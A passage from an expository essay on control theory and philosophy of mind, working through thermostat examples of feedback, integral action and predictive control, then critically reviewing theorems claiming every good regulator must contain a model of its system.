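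The sensor also has to measure the right thing. If a candle next to the thermostat warms the sensor by 5 °C, the sensor will stay between 20 and 21 °C while the rest of the room stays between 15 and 16 °C. The thermostat won't correct this, because its readings are within the target range.

### Three ways to heat a room

Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the target is 20 °C. In each step, the room loses a fraction c of its temperature and the heater adds u, so the next temperature is

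T′ = (1 − c)T + u.

The temperature settles when the heater adds as much as the room loses, which means u = cT.

An installer could use feedforward, which means choosing actions from a prediction of what a disturbance or command will do, before any error appears. If the installer estimates that c is 0.10, the heater should add a constant 2, because 0.10 × 20 = 2. Proportional feedback instead adds heat in proportion to the measured error, for example u = 0.4(20 − T), where 0.4 is called the gain. Integral action adds a second term to this, here 0.05 times the total of all the errors so far. The room settles at these temperatures:

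| Method | If c is 0.10 | If c is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, assuming c = 0.10 | 20.0 °C | 16.7 °C |
| Proportional feedback | 16.0 °C | 15.4 °C |
| Proportional feedback with integral action | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C |

Feedforward holds the room exactly at the target temperature if the estimate is right. If the estimate is wrong, the room stays at the wrong temperature indefinitely, because nothing measures the result. Proportional feedback leaves the room colder in both cases, but the change in c that lowers the temperature by 3.3 °C with feedforward lowers it by only 0.6 °C with proportional feedback.

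Proportional feedback falls short of the target because the heater runs only when there is an error. At 20 °C it would add nothing, and the room would cool. At 16 °C, the error of 4 produces 1.6 units of heat, which is what the room loses. A higher gain reduces the shortfall, but when c is 0.10, a gain of 1.9 makes each correction overshoot so far that the temperature never settles. Even at that limit, the heater would balance the losses only at 19.0 °C.

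The Watt governor has the same limitation. The steam engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the governor is a proportional controller, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed when it has more work to do. Textbooks usually say the governor keeps the speed constant, but if it did, the arms would stay at the same angle and couldn't let in the extra steam. Weinberger therefore thinks it is more accurate to say that the governor matches the supply of steam to the workload than that it fixes the speed.

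### How the stored error replaces the missing knowledge

Integral action removes the shortfall because the total of past errors keeps changing until the error is zero. While the room is too cold, each step adds to the total, and the heater's output rises. If the room gets too warm, the errors are negative and the total falls. The temperature can therefore settle only at 20 °C. The proportional term is then zero, so the total alone sets the heater's output, which must match the heat the room is losing.

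If c is 0.10, the room loses 2 units of heat per step at 20 °C, so the total settles at 40, which supplies 0.05 × 40 = 2 units. If c is 0.12, the room loses 2.4 units and the total settles at 48. Nobody has to estimate c in advance. If an engineer adds integral action after the room has settled at 16.0 °C (with c at 0.10), the temperature reaches 18.6 °C after 10 steps and 19.6 °C after 20.

Someone who knew it was 0 °C outside could work out c from the stored total. But the total alone doesn't show why the room needs that much heat. A total of 30 might mean that the room has better insulation, that guests are adding half a unit of heat per step, or that it is 5 °C outside. The controller supplies 1.5 units in each case. Under the internal model principle, a result in control theory, the stored total counts as a model of a constant disturbance.

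The correction is complete only if the disturbance stays constant. If the outside temperature falls by half a degree per step, the heater's output must rise by 0.05 per step, and the stored total rises that fast only while the error is 1 °C. The room therefore stays at about 19 °C while the outside temperature keeps falling.

A rough prediction helps here. Suppose an outdoor sensor makes the heater add 0.12 units for each degree that the outside temperature falls, when the right amount is 0.10. This feedforward correction is slightly too large, so the room stays 0.2 °C too warm instead of 1 °C too cold. A model that is wrong by 20% still removes four-fifths of the error, and feedback limits the error that the model introduces.

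Living things also combine feedback and feedforward. When people turn their heads, signals from the inner ear turn their eyes the other way before the image has time to blur. This reflex is feedforward, but any remaining blur gradually adjusts its strength. The body also releases insulin before a meal, an example Weinberger takes from research on how organisms anticipate their needs. He is unsure how much of this anticipation requires feedforward, since a feedback system can also appear to predict if evolution or experience has adjusted its target to typical conditions.

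### Where correcting errors is not enough

Feedback corrects errors after they appear, so it can fail if corrections take too long to work. Suppose the heat in the example takes extra steps to reach the room, and the controller uses proportional feedback with a gain of 0.4. The temperature still settles with a delay of three steps, but with four, the controller keeps adding heat after enough is on its way, then stops for too long, and the temperature swings without settling. A lower gain would prevent this but leave the room colder. With a delay of ten steps, the gain has to be below about 0.21 for the temperature to settle, which leaves the room below 14 °C.

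Delay is more serious in an unstable system like Doyle's, where deviations grow by themselves. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, proportional feedback can control it easily when corrections act at once, but no gain works if they take ten steps or more to arrive. At 50% growth per step, a delay of two steps is already too long.

Feedback can also fail because the controller's pushes are too weak. If each push can change the deviation by at most 1, and the deviation grows by 10% per step, no controller can recover the system once the deviation exceeds 10, with or without a model, because the deviation then grows by more than any push can remove. A model could only have helped earlier, by predicting the danger in time to avoid it.

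Integral action causes another problem when the heater reaches its limit. Suppose the heater can add at most 2.2 units per step, and someone leaves a window open for 100 steps, which raises c from 0.10 to 0.12. The room cools to 18.3 °C with the heater at full power, and the stored total grows from 40 to almost 200. After someone closes the window, the heater stays at full power until the total has come down, so the room is too warm for more than 80 steps. Engineers call this windup, and they can prevent it without a model of the room, for example by not adding to the total while the heater is at its limit.

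To reach some goals, an agent must first increase the error it is trying to reduce. Suppose a robot steers towards its charger, which is behind a long wall. It will drive up to the wall and stay there, because every way around initially takes it farther from the charger. More power or a faster sensor wouldn't help. The robot could use a map, or it could follow a painted line around the wall, using feedback to correct its distance from the line. Someone must find the route first, but the robot itself doesn't need a model if the route never changes.

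### Controllers that do predict

A Smith predictor, which the engineer Otto Smith devised in the 1950s, uses a model to deal with delay. For the room with a ten-step delay, it runs two simulations, one in which heat from the heater arrives immediately and one in which it arrives ten steps late. The controller acts on the temperature in the first simulation plus the difference between the real temperature and the temperature in the second.

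If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the room, this difference is always zero. The controller then acts as if there were no delay, and the room warms as it would without one, but ten steps later. The gain can be 0.4 again. But the predictor can't make heat arrive sooner, so if someone opens a window, the room still cools for ten steps before any correction reaches it.

If the model assumes a delay of 10 steps, the room temperature still settles when the real delay is 12 steps, but not when it is 15. The model predicts that the heat has already arrived, so when the room is still cold, the controller adds more heat as if there were a new disturbance. In an unstable system, the standard Smith predictor fails even if its model is only slightly wrong, because any gap between the simulation and reality keeps growing. A controller can avoid this by restarting its prediction from each new measurement.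 But if deviations grow by 10% per step and corrections take ten steps, a disturbance of 1 still grows to 2.6 before the first correction arrives.

Model predictive control uses a model to plan ahead. At each step, the controller simulates possible sequences of actions over some number of future steps and finds the sequence with the best predicted result. It takes only the first action of that sequence, measures what happened and plans again.

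Suppose a hall is at 10 °C and has to be at 20 °C when an audience arrives. The heater can add at most 4 units per step, and the model sets c to 0.10. The controller predicts the hall will reach 20.3 °C after four steps at full power, so it starts four steps before the audience is due. A thermostat whose target changed only when the audience arrived would start four steps too late. But if c is really 0.12, the controller will have heated the hall to only 19.3 °C when the audience arrives. It can measure that the hall is warming too slowly, but it is already using full power and should have started a step earlier.

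The same error in the model does less harm once the hall is warm. Suppose the controller always chooses the heat that its model predicts will bring the next temperature to exactly 20 °C. If the true value of c is 0.12 and the model uses 0.10, the hall settles at 19.6 °C. Feedforward with the same wrong value settled at 16.7 °C because it never used a measurement, whereas this controller replans from the measured temperature at each step. It can remove the remaining 0.4 °C by assuming that its latest prediction error will recur, which has the same effect as integral action.

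Planning can also get the robot around the wall, but only if the detour fits within the planned steps. If the robot simulates 20 steps but needs 30 to get closer to the charger, every plan it considers looks worse than staying at the wall. An error in the map could also send it towards a doorway that isn't there.

A controller that keeps learning its model as it works can still fail, because good control leaves it without the information it needs. Suppose the controller has to learn both c and b, the warming from one unit of heat. If it holds the room at exactly 20 °C by adding 2 units per step, every record fits c = 0.10 and b = 1, but also c = 0.20 and b = 2, or any other pair in which b is ten times c. The estimates can drift among these pairs without any prediction looking wrong. Eventually they may be so far off that control fails. The temperature then swings, which provides the missing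 evidence, and the controller learns a good model again until the next failure. Engineers call this bursting. The slot-machine player had a similar problem, because her choices never produced the evidence that would have corrected her.

### Whether a thermostat contains a model

People who agree about what a thermostat does still disagree about whether it contains a model. On one view, only the designer has a model. The designer has to know that heaters warm rooms and that this heater is powerful enough, while the thermostat just follows a rule, turning a switch when its sensor crosses a threshold. Unlike a Smith predictor, the thermostat has no part that simulates the room, with quantities that change in the same way as the real temperature. The same thermostat would work equally well in thousands of different rooms.

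If correlation with the environment is enough to count as a model, as one could reply, then a thermometer on the wall also qualifies, though it controls nothing. Its reading shares mutual information with the room's temperature, just as the sensor's does.

The correlation standard also gives odd results when control improves. The better a thermostat works, the less its reading varies. If it could hold the room at exactly 20 °C, the reading would have zero entropy and couldn't provide information about anything. The heater's output would still vary with the weather, but so does a gas bill, which would not usually be called a model of the weather.

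A better reply is that the rule stores the designer's knowledge. Suppose a doctor writes instructions for treating a common illness, and a nurse follows them without knowing why they work. The nurse's success still depends on the doctor's knowledge. A thermostat works because someone chose its rule over many that would have failed, such as a rule that turns the heater on when the room is too hot. Natural selection played the same role for reflexes. Defenders of the first view answer that a device's origin is separate from its operation. A technician can fully explain how a thermostat works from its sensor, thresholds and switch, without reading the designer's notes.

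I think each side is right about what it emphasises. Past evidence about heaters explains why the thermostat has a good rule, but the thermostat doesn't predict anything when it follows the rule. So its success is a counterexample to the claim that a successful regulator must itself make predictions, but not to the claim that reliable success must depend on evidence about the environment, whether in a designer's mind or in a history of trial and error.

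There is also a mathematical argument for a hidden model, but it doesn't establish which model the rule contains. In some problems, including the earlier one of keeping a boat on course, a simple feedback rule produces exactly the same actions as an ideal planner with a complete model, so one could say that the rule contains the model implicitly. The boat's controller was the best one for a designer who believed that deviations persisted unless corrected and who cared equally about deviations and effort. But a designer who believed that deviations grew by 10% per step, and who gave effort 1.66 times as much weight, would have built an identical controller. Someone who knew the designer's priorities could infer the designer's beliefs from the rule, but the rule alone is compatible with many combinations of the two.

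### The governor's arms and Brooks's robots

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the Watt governor. In 1995, Tim van Gelder proposed it as an example of how a mind might work without representations, which are internal states that stand in for something else. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how much to adjust the valve, make the adjustment and repeat the cycle. The real governor has no separate steps like these.

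In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel replies that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. He defines a representation as something that carries information about something else for a user, and the user here is the valve. A spinning flywheel can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn its speed into a form that could move the valve.

Van Gelder argued that the angle doesn't correlate properly with the speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel answers that representations can be late or wrong. A radiation alarm that had only ever given false alarms would still represent radiation leaks. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. But Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something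 it also influences.

Bechtel makes a convincing case that the governor's arms are a representation by his definition, which requires only that they stand in for the current speed. That isn't a world model, because nothing in the governor can be used to predict the speed after the load changes or the valve opens. The governor can therefore have a representation in Bechtel's sense and still work without predicting, which is most of what van Gelder wanted the example to show.

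The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a related conclusion by building robots. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple kinds of intelligence, and that it is better to use the world as its own model. His robots had layers that each connected sensing to action. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot could move without first combining its measurements into a single map.

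Critics took Brooks to be rejecting every kind of representation. He later called this criticism invalid, in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study with the same title as his paper. He had rejected the traditional schemes, in which a program keeps track of each individual object, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". His position is therefore mainly about how much a robot should store when it could look instead.

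### What happens when the environment changes

Some of these disagreements don't change what anyone should expect to happen. Suppose the belt that drives a governor's spindle starts to slip, so the spindle turns 10% slower than it should at any engine speed. The valve still needs the same opening to carry the same load, so the arms have to reach the same angle, and the engine settles at a speed about 11% higher. Bechtel could say that the arms now misrepresent the speed, and Van Gelder could just change a number in his equations, but both would predict the same 11% increase.

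The views about the thermostat differ more in what they lead people to expect. If the thermostat has only a rule, it should keep following that rule after any change, and succeed only if the rule still suits the conditions. It will therefore cope with better insulation or a colder winter, but fail if someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner. The view that the rule stores the designer's knowledge leads to the same predictions, and adds that the thermostat should be most reliable in the conditions the designer had evidence about. The correlation between the sensor and the temperature is a poor guide to whether the thermostat will work. After the air conditioner is installed, the sensor tracks the temperature as accurately as before, but the thermostat makes a cold room colder.

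If a device contains a model in the stricter sense, correcting the model should improve the device's actions without a redesign of the rest. An engineer who learns that a room's heating delay has risen from 10 to 15 steps can change that number in the Smith predictor, and the temperature will settle again. A controller that also learns from its results could detect that the "heater" now cools the room and stop using it for heating. An ordinary thermostat has only its rule to correct, so someone has to notice the failure and work out a new rule.

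Brooks's approach implies that a robot that reacts to what it senses will go around a chair someone has moved, while one that relies on an old map may drive into it. But the reactive robot may repeatedly set off towards a locked door that it can't see from where it is, while a robot that remembers the door is locked can choose another route. Bechtel cites an argument by Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio that long-range planning needs richer representations because it depends on things that can't be sensed at the time.

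## Theorems that a good regulator must be a model

Several theorems seem to imply that every good regulator must be, or must have, a model of what it regulates, even though a thermostat works without predicting anything. The theorems developed from earlier results about how much information regulation requires, and those results don't involve models.

### How much a regulator has to know

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose a current carries a boat 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres past its mooring, and the pilot can correct this by either 1 or 2 metres. The boat ends up this many metres past the mooring:

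| Drift | Correction of 1 m | Correction of 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | −1 |
| 2 m | 1 | 0 |
| 3 m | 2 | 1 |
| 4 m | 3 | 2 |

If the pilot uses the smaller correction for drifts of 1 and 3 metres and the larger one for drifts of 2 and 4, the boat always ends up at 0 or 2. No rule can bring it to the same place every time, because no number appears twice in a column. With two corrections, the pilot can therefore bring at most two of the four drifts to any one position. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The law can also be stated in bits. Four equally likely drifts have an entropy of 2 bits, and a choice between two corrections can remove at most 1 bit, so at least 1 bit remains in the outcome.

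The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes unless the regulator responds to them differently. This assumption would fail if a jetty stopped the boat at the mooring every time, and the pilot would then need no corrections.

A pilot with four corrections could always reach the mooring, but only by knowing the drift. Touchette and Lloyd, in papers published in 2000 and 2004, calculated how much such knowledge can help. They measured control by how far it reduces the entropy of a system's state, and proved that

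reduction with sensing ≤ largest reduction without sensing + I,

where I is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action.

The limit follows from grouping the occasions by which action the controller takes. Within each group the action is always the same, so it can't reduce the entropy by more than an action chosen without sensing could. Knowing which action the controller took already reduces the average uncertainty about the initial state by I. Combining the groups can only add uncertainty about the final state, so the total reduction can't exceed I plus the most that an action chosen without sensing could achieve.

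For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller can turn it over or leave it alone. Without a sensor, neither action reduces the coin's entropy of 1 bit. If a sensor identifies the side correctly 80% of the time, and the controller turns the coin over whenever the sensor reports tails, the coin ends up heads 80% of the time. Its entropy falls by 0.28 bits, which equals the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the coin's original side.

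A controller that could replace the coin with one showing heads would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without sensing anything. Similarly, a feedforward heater with a constant output of the right size can bring a room to 20 °C from any starting temperature. A regulator therefore needs information only to remove uncertainty that it can't remove without sensing. Even then, the theorem requires only a correlation between the system and the action, which is the weakest sense of "model".

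When deviations grow by themselves, a regulator needs new information at a steady rate. If a deviation grows by a factor of *a* per step, the range of possible deviations grows by the same factor, which adds log₂ *a* bits of uncertainty. The channel from the sensor to the controller must carry at least that many bits per step, or the deviation will eventually escape control. In a linear system with several growing patterns of deviation, the required rates add up. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of this data-rate limit in the early 2000s. For growth of 10% per step, the limit is 0.14 bits per step, so one yes-or-no message every seven steps is just enough. A controller that receives so little data has to predict how the deviation grows between messages, even if simple feedback would be enough with a precise measurement at every step.

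### What Conant and Ashby proved

Ashby later made a much stronger claim. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that their theorem required designers of regulators to build models, which had previously seemed optional. They also thought the theorem showed that a brain, if it is an efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

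Conant and Ashby's set-up has three main variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, S includes the bird's flight, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby first describe success as keeping Z within a set of good outcomes, but for the proof they define it as minimizing the entropy of Z.

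Suppose half of all days are mild and half are cold, and a room has a gas heater and an electric heater of equal power:

| | No heater | Gas | Electric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day | 16 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 24 °C |
| Cold day | 12 °C | 16 °C | 16 °C | 20 °C |

Suppose a regulator always runs one heater on mild days. On cold days, it runs both heaters half the time and only the gas heater the other half. The room is at 20 °C on three-quarters of days and at 16 °C on the rest, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the regulator runs both heaters on more of the cold days, the room is at 20 °C even more often, and the entropy falls. It reaches zero when the regulator runs both heaters on every cold day.

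The general proof works the same way. Suppose that in some state of the system, a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. If it instead always produced whichever of the two is more common overall when in that state, the distribution of outcomes would be more uneven and its entropy lower. (If the two are equally common, either will do.) A regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy must therefore produce a single outcome in each state.

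The regulator might still produce that outcome in several ways. On mild days, for example, it could toss a coin to choose between gas and electricity without affecting the temperature. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and exclude it from the simplest regulator. Such a regulator has one fixed response to each state, so R is a deterministic function of S. They call this function a model.

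Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models even by this definition, because they contain needless randomness, so the theorem does not support the word "every" in their paper's title. It is also unclear whether a regulator without randomness is simpler in practice. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, points out that it might take more work to build.

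### Why the theorem doesn't require a world model

A function from states to responses can be trivial. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest good regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a deterministic function of the hole's location, so this regulator counts as a model of that location even though it contains no information about where the hole is.

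Even a regulator whose response varies with the system's state may not need to model the system. The proof in Conant and Ashby's paper assumes that the regulator receives the exact state, so the regulator could count as a model by copying its input. Wentworth (2021) makes this objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* and suggests that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

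A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. In the heating example, a regulator that ran no heater on mild days and the gas heater on cold ones would keep the room at 16 °C every day, which is as predictable as 20 °C but less comfortable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) cites Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F (177 °C). Minimizing entropy can even conflict with reaching the target. Someone who wanted the room at 24 °C would do best to run both heaters every day, which gives 24 °C on mild days and 20 °C on cold ones, even though the outcome then has an entropy of 1 bit instead of zero. This conflict counts against the reply, suggested to Thobani by a reviewer, that narrowing the range of outcomes is the hard part and the target is a matter of choice.

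Another objection concerns what the regulator senses. Harwood's main example is a thermostat that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature. One commenter replied that an ordinary thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome Z, and has no direct access to S. The proof's set-up therefore doesn't cover ordinary thermostats.

Conant and Ashby had anticipated this. They argue that a regulator that responds to errors still receives information about disturbances, but only after they have affected the system. They call this method "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error must occur before the regulator can correct it. Their example is a cow in a stream of icy air. Sensors in its skin detect the cold and trigger extra heat production before its blood cools. A brain centre that responds to falling blood temperature acts only as a reserve.

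This is a fair point about sudden disturbances, but if a disturbance stays constant, feedback with integral action can eventually remove the whole error. A thermostat could also fit the set-up if we consider one moment at a time and treat the latest temperature as part of S. The regulator would then have to choose without knowing the next disturbance, so the theorem would have to allow for imperfect knowledge.

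### Imperfect knowledge and limited memory

Wentworth's repair begins with a regulator that sees only a signal X and has to infer what it can about S. If the regulator maximises expected utility, it has no reason to respond differently to two signals that imply the same probabilities for S. For example, if a falling barometer and a red morning sky each imply a 30% chance of rain, a person should make the same choice about an umbrella after seeing either. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it calculated the probabilities from the signal and then used only those probabilities to choose its response.

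Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. A regulator can maximise expected utility separately for each signal, but it can't minimise overall entropy that way. If a room is always at 20 °C on mild days and always at 16 °C on cold days, and the two kinds of day are equally common, its temperature has zero entropy on each kind of day but 1 bit overall.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves that the result does hold for entropy. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a certain signal with A and sometimes with B. Its distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the one it would get by always choosing A after that signal and the one it would get by always choosing B. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and higher unless the parts are identical. The regulator can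 therefore do at least as well by always choosing one of the two. The proof also allows the outcome to depend partly on chance and doesn't need Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

Harwood emphasises that these results describe only a regulator's behaviour. A person could follow a memorised list of which skies mean they should carry an umbrella, without ever working out a probability. Someone who always carries an umbrella also counts as a good regulator if that is the best policy.

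Wentworth adds a delay and a memory limit to draw conclusions about what is inside the regulator. The regulator sees X, stores some information M, and loses access to X before it learns which of many possible "games", or decision problems, it has to play. It must choose optimally in every game while storing as little information as possible.

Suppose someone hears a weather report in the evening and writes a note to read in the morning. The report implies a 10%, 30% or 60% chance of rain. If the only decision will be whether to carry an umbrella, which is worthwhile above 25%, the note can just read "carry" or "leave". But if the person may instead have to decide whether to cancel a garden party, which is worthwhile above 50%, the note must distinguish all three forecasts, because any two of them call for different choices in at least one of the decisions. If a decision with any threshold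 might come up, every different probability needs a different note.

Wentworth's proof shows that M corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities for S that the signal implies, although the regulator may encode them in any form. If two signals imply different probabilities, some game has different best choices for them, so M must differ. If they imply the same probabilities, storing different notes would waste memory.

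The accuracy comes from the demand for perfect choices. A person who rounded the chance of rain to the nearest 10% would be off by at most 5 percentage points. When choosing between two acts, they would lose on average at most 5% of the combined losses from the two possible mistakes. Someone who can accept that loss needs only eleven different notes.

The limit on memory also matters, because without it a person could copy the whole weather report and interpret it the next morning. M must contain a belief about the state of the system, which isn't necessarily a full world model. That belief covers how the environment responds to actions only if those responses were uncertain, the signal provided evidence about them, and some possible game depends on them. Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of goals, but they recover transition probabilities.

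### Copying the source of a disturbance

The internal model principle, a theorem in control engineering that Francis and Wonham published in 1976, uses a much more specific idea of a model. It concerns regulators that eliminate errors completely. In Wonham's summary in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. Engineers call that source the exosystem, and for a heater it might be the weather.

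The simplest exosystem produces a disturbance that stays constant. The stored total in a controller with integral action follows the same rule whenever the error is zero, and in that sense it is a model of the disturbance.

A constant stored total is no longer enough if the weather keeps changing. Suppose the outside temperature rises and falls smoothly by 5 °C around its average, once every 24 steps. If the room from the earlier example loses a tenth of the temperature difference per step, its temperature swings by about 1 °C on either side of 20 °C, even though the heater has integral action. The stored total changes only when there is an error, so it can't keep rising and falling with the weather unless the room keeps departing from 20 °C.

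An engineer can remove the swing by adding a second total of past errors, in which the error from k steps ago is multiplied by cos(2πk/24). An error from 24 steps ago counts in full, and one from 12 steps ago counts with the opposite sign. If the errors stop, this total keeps oscillating with a period of 24 steps. When the controller adds 0.05 times this total to the heater's output, the swing gradually disappears, and the oscillating total supplies the changing heat that the weather requires.

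The engineer doesn't have to know how far the outside temperature swings or when it is coldest, because the early errors set the size and timing of the oscillation. But the period has to be exact. If the engineer sets it to 25 steps instead of 24, the room's temperature still swings by about 0.2 °C on either side, compared with 1 °C before.

The blog post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* gives a short algebraic derivation for linear systems. It shows that the error can shrink to zero only if the controller's mathematical description contains the signal's pattern as a factor. This means the controller must be able to keep producing that pattern after its input has fallen to zero.

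Wonham proves a more general version that doesn't require linearity. It assumes that the whole system settles into behaviour that the exosystem determines, and that the error is then zero. It also assumes error feedback: the outside world affects the controller only through the error, so the controller runs by itself once the error is zero. The last assumption is that the controller's states over time are enough to identify the exosystem's state. Under these assumptions, different states of the exosystem correspond to different states of the controller, and both change according to the same rule.

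A controller with an outdoor thermometer could cancel the swing exactly without an oscillator by applying a feedforward correction of the right size. But this violates the assumption of error feedback, and the correction is no longer exact if the room's insulation changes. Wonham argues that a controller needs both error feedback and an internal model to keep regulation perfect across a wide enough range of such changes.

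The principle doesn't require a model of the room, although the designer must know enough about the room to keep the system stable. It also doesn't apply to regulators that are good but not perfect. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that an ordinary on-off thermostat lacks an internal model of constants, which is consistent with the principle because the temperature keeps moving between the thermostat's two thresholds.

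The goal may also be less demanding than following a continuous signal exactly. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the regulation of continuous signals with the regulation of events. Suppose a heater only has to start at roughly the same time each morning. A timer that ran an hour slow over a day would be good enough if sunrise reset it every day, but without the resets its error would grow by about an hour each day.

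### Springs and rocks that meet the definition

*The Internal Model Principle*, a blog post explaining the theorem, reduces it to a statement about two systems that change together. If one runs by itself, the two have the same structure at some level of detail. A commenter objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The blogger largely agreed, but explained that the assumptions are supposed to hold naturally when a real controller is doing its job.

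Thobani argues that the definition of a model is too weak even if the assumptions hold. In one example, a bicycle with a suspension spring rides over ground whose slope keeps halving until it is level. The spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground, and Thobani counts regulation as perfect once the frame has stopped moving up and down. The spring then meets all the conditions, but it tracks the ground only because the ground pushes on it, so nobody could use it to predict the next bump.

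One could require that the exosystem have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock also contains a clock, such as the steady decay of radioactive atoms. The rock's location and the time together determine the height of the current wave. For instance, the wave is high if the rock is on the beach and an even number of waves have followed the first, or if the rock is on the seabed and the number is odd. An observer who groups the rock's states in this way can make them mirror the waves perfectly, although the rock does not use the information.

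Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use. The oscillating total in the heater meets this condition, because the heater acts on it and it would keep reproducing the daily cycle even if the sensor's signal were fixed at zero error. The objection shows that the mathematical definition also covers things that aren't models, but it doesn't count against the cases that engineers had in mind. It does undermine Thobani's main target, the use of the principle as proof that brains simulate the world.

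### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that every good regulator has a model, at least in a deterministic world with discrete time steps. They get this result by redefining "having a model" to mean that an observer can consistently interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment.

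In their definition of good regulation, an observer chooses a set of acceptable situations, each combining a state of the regulator with a state of the environment. The regulator is good if some of these situations lead only to one another, so a system that starts in one of them always stays in an acceptable situation.

Suppose a room warms by 1 °C per step when a thermostat's switch is on and cools by 1 °C when it is off. After each step, the switch turns on if the temperature is 19 °C, turns off if it is 21 °C, and otherwise stays as it was. Starting with the switch on at 19 °C, the system cycles through four situations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

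An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believes the room is at 19 or 20 °C and heats it for one step should expect 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reads 21 °C, the switch turns off, and the new belief is that the temperature is 20 or 21 °C. The reading has ruled out 20 °C, but Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget information. Both beliefs imply that the temperature is acceptable.

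The general proof does the same for any good regulator. Virgo and colleagues take a set of situations that lead only to one another, and interpret each state of the regulator as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur with it in that set. These beliefs never rule out the true state, because the system never leaves the set. They also prove the converse, that if an observer can attribute consistent beliefs of this kind to a regulator, and those beliefs always imply that the goal is met, then the regulator is good. Their theorem, unlike the related one by Baltieri and colleagues, doesn't assume that the regulator can observe everything it controls.

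The beliefs may be trivial. An observer could interpret a doorstop as believing that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop can hold it. The doorstop has only one state, so this belief can never change. Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take this interpretation seriously, and they contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

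The observer also supplies most of the content. To attribute the beliefs, the observer has to know how the environment works and which situations lead to which. If the same thermostat would work in a thousand different rooms, an observer could attribute a thousand different models to it. Because good regulation and consistent beliefs are equivalent here, learning that a device "has a model" in this sense shows only that it regulates. Seth and colleagues' test, whether the attribution leads to new predictions, is harder to pass.

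### Regulation as compression

Ruffini measures regulation by how simple the results are to describe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A temperature record of 20 °C at every step has a very short program, while an irregular record needs a longer one. Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two interacting programs and compares the complexity of the output with the regulator on and off. The gap Δ is the number of bits by which the regulator reduces that complexity.

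Ruffini then asks which pairs of programs could explain the simpler output, given a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of program length. Let M be the information that the two programs share, meaning the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. The theorem states that the probability of any particular pair is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. A pair that shares 10 fewer bits than the gap can therefore have a probability of at most about C/1,000.

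The proof uses two facts. First, the world's program can produce the unregulated output, so it must be at least about as complex as that output. Second, a pair of world and regulator programs becomes less probable as its joint description gets longer than the observed output requires. If the world is complex, the joint description can therefore be short only if the two programs share much of their information.

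Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it very likely that the regulator carries information about the world. This doesn't follow from the bound, because many improbable pairs can together be probable. Suppose a faulty alarm would produce 1,000 random beeps and silences, and a regulator switches it off. The gap is about 1,000 bits, but the regulator's program is only a few bits long, so it can share at most a few bits of information with the world. Each pattern of beeps is extremely improbable, as the bound requires, but there are 2^1,000 patterns, and switching off the alarm would work for all of them.

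This is much the same problem that the constant putter posed for Conant and Ashby, since a simple action can have a large effect on the outcome. A regulator that succeeds only when its actions match the details of one particular world would be a better indication of shared information.

### What each theorem requires

The theorems differ most in how accurate the supposed model has to be:

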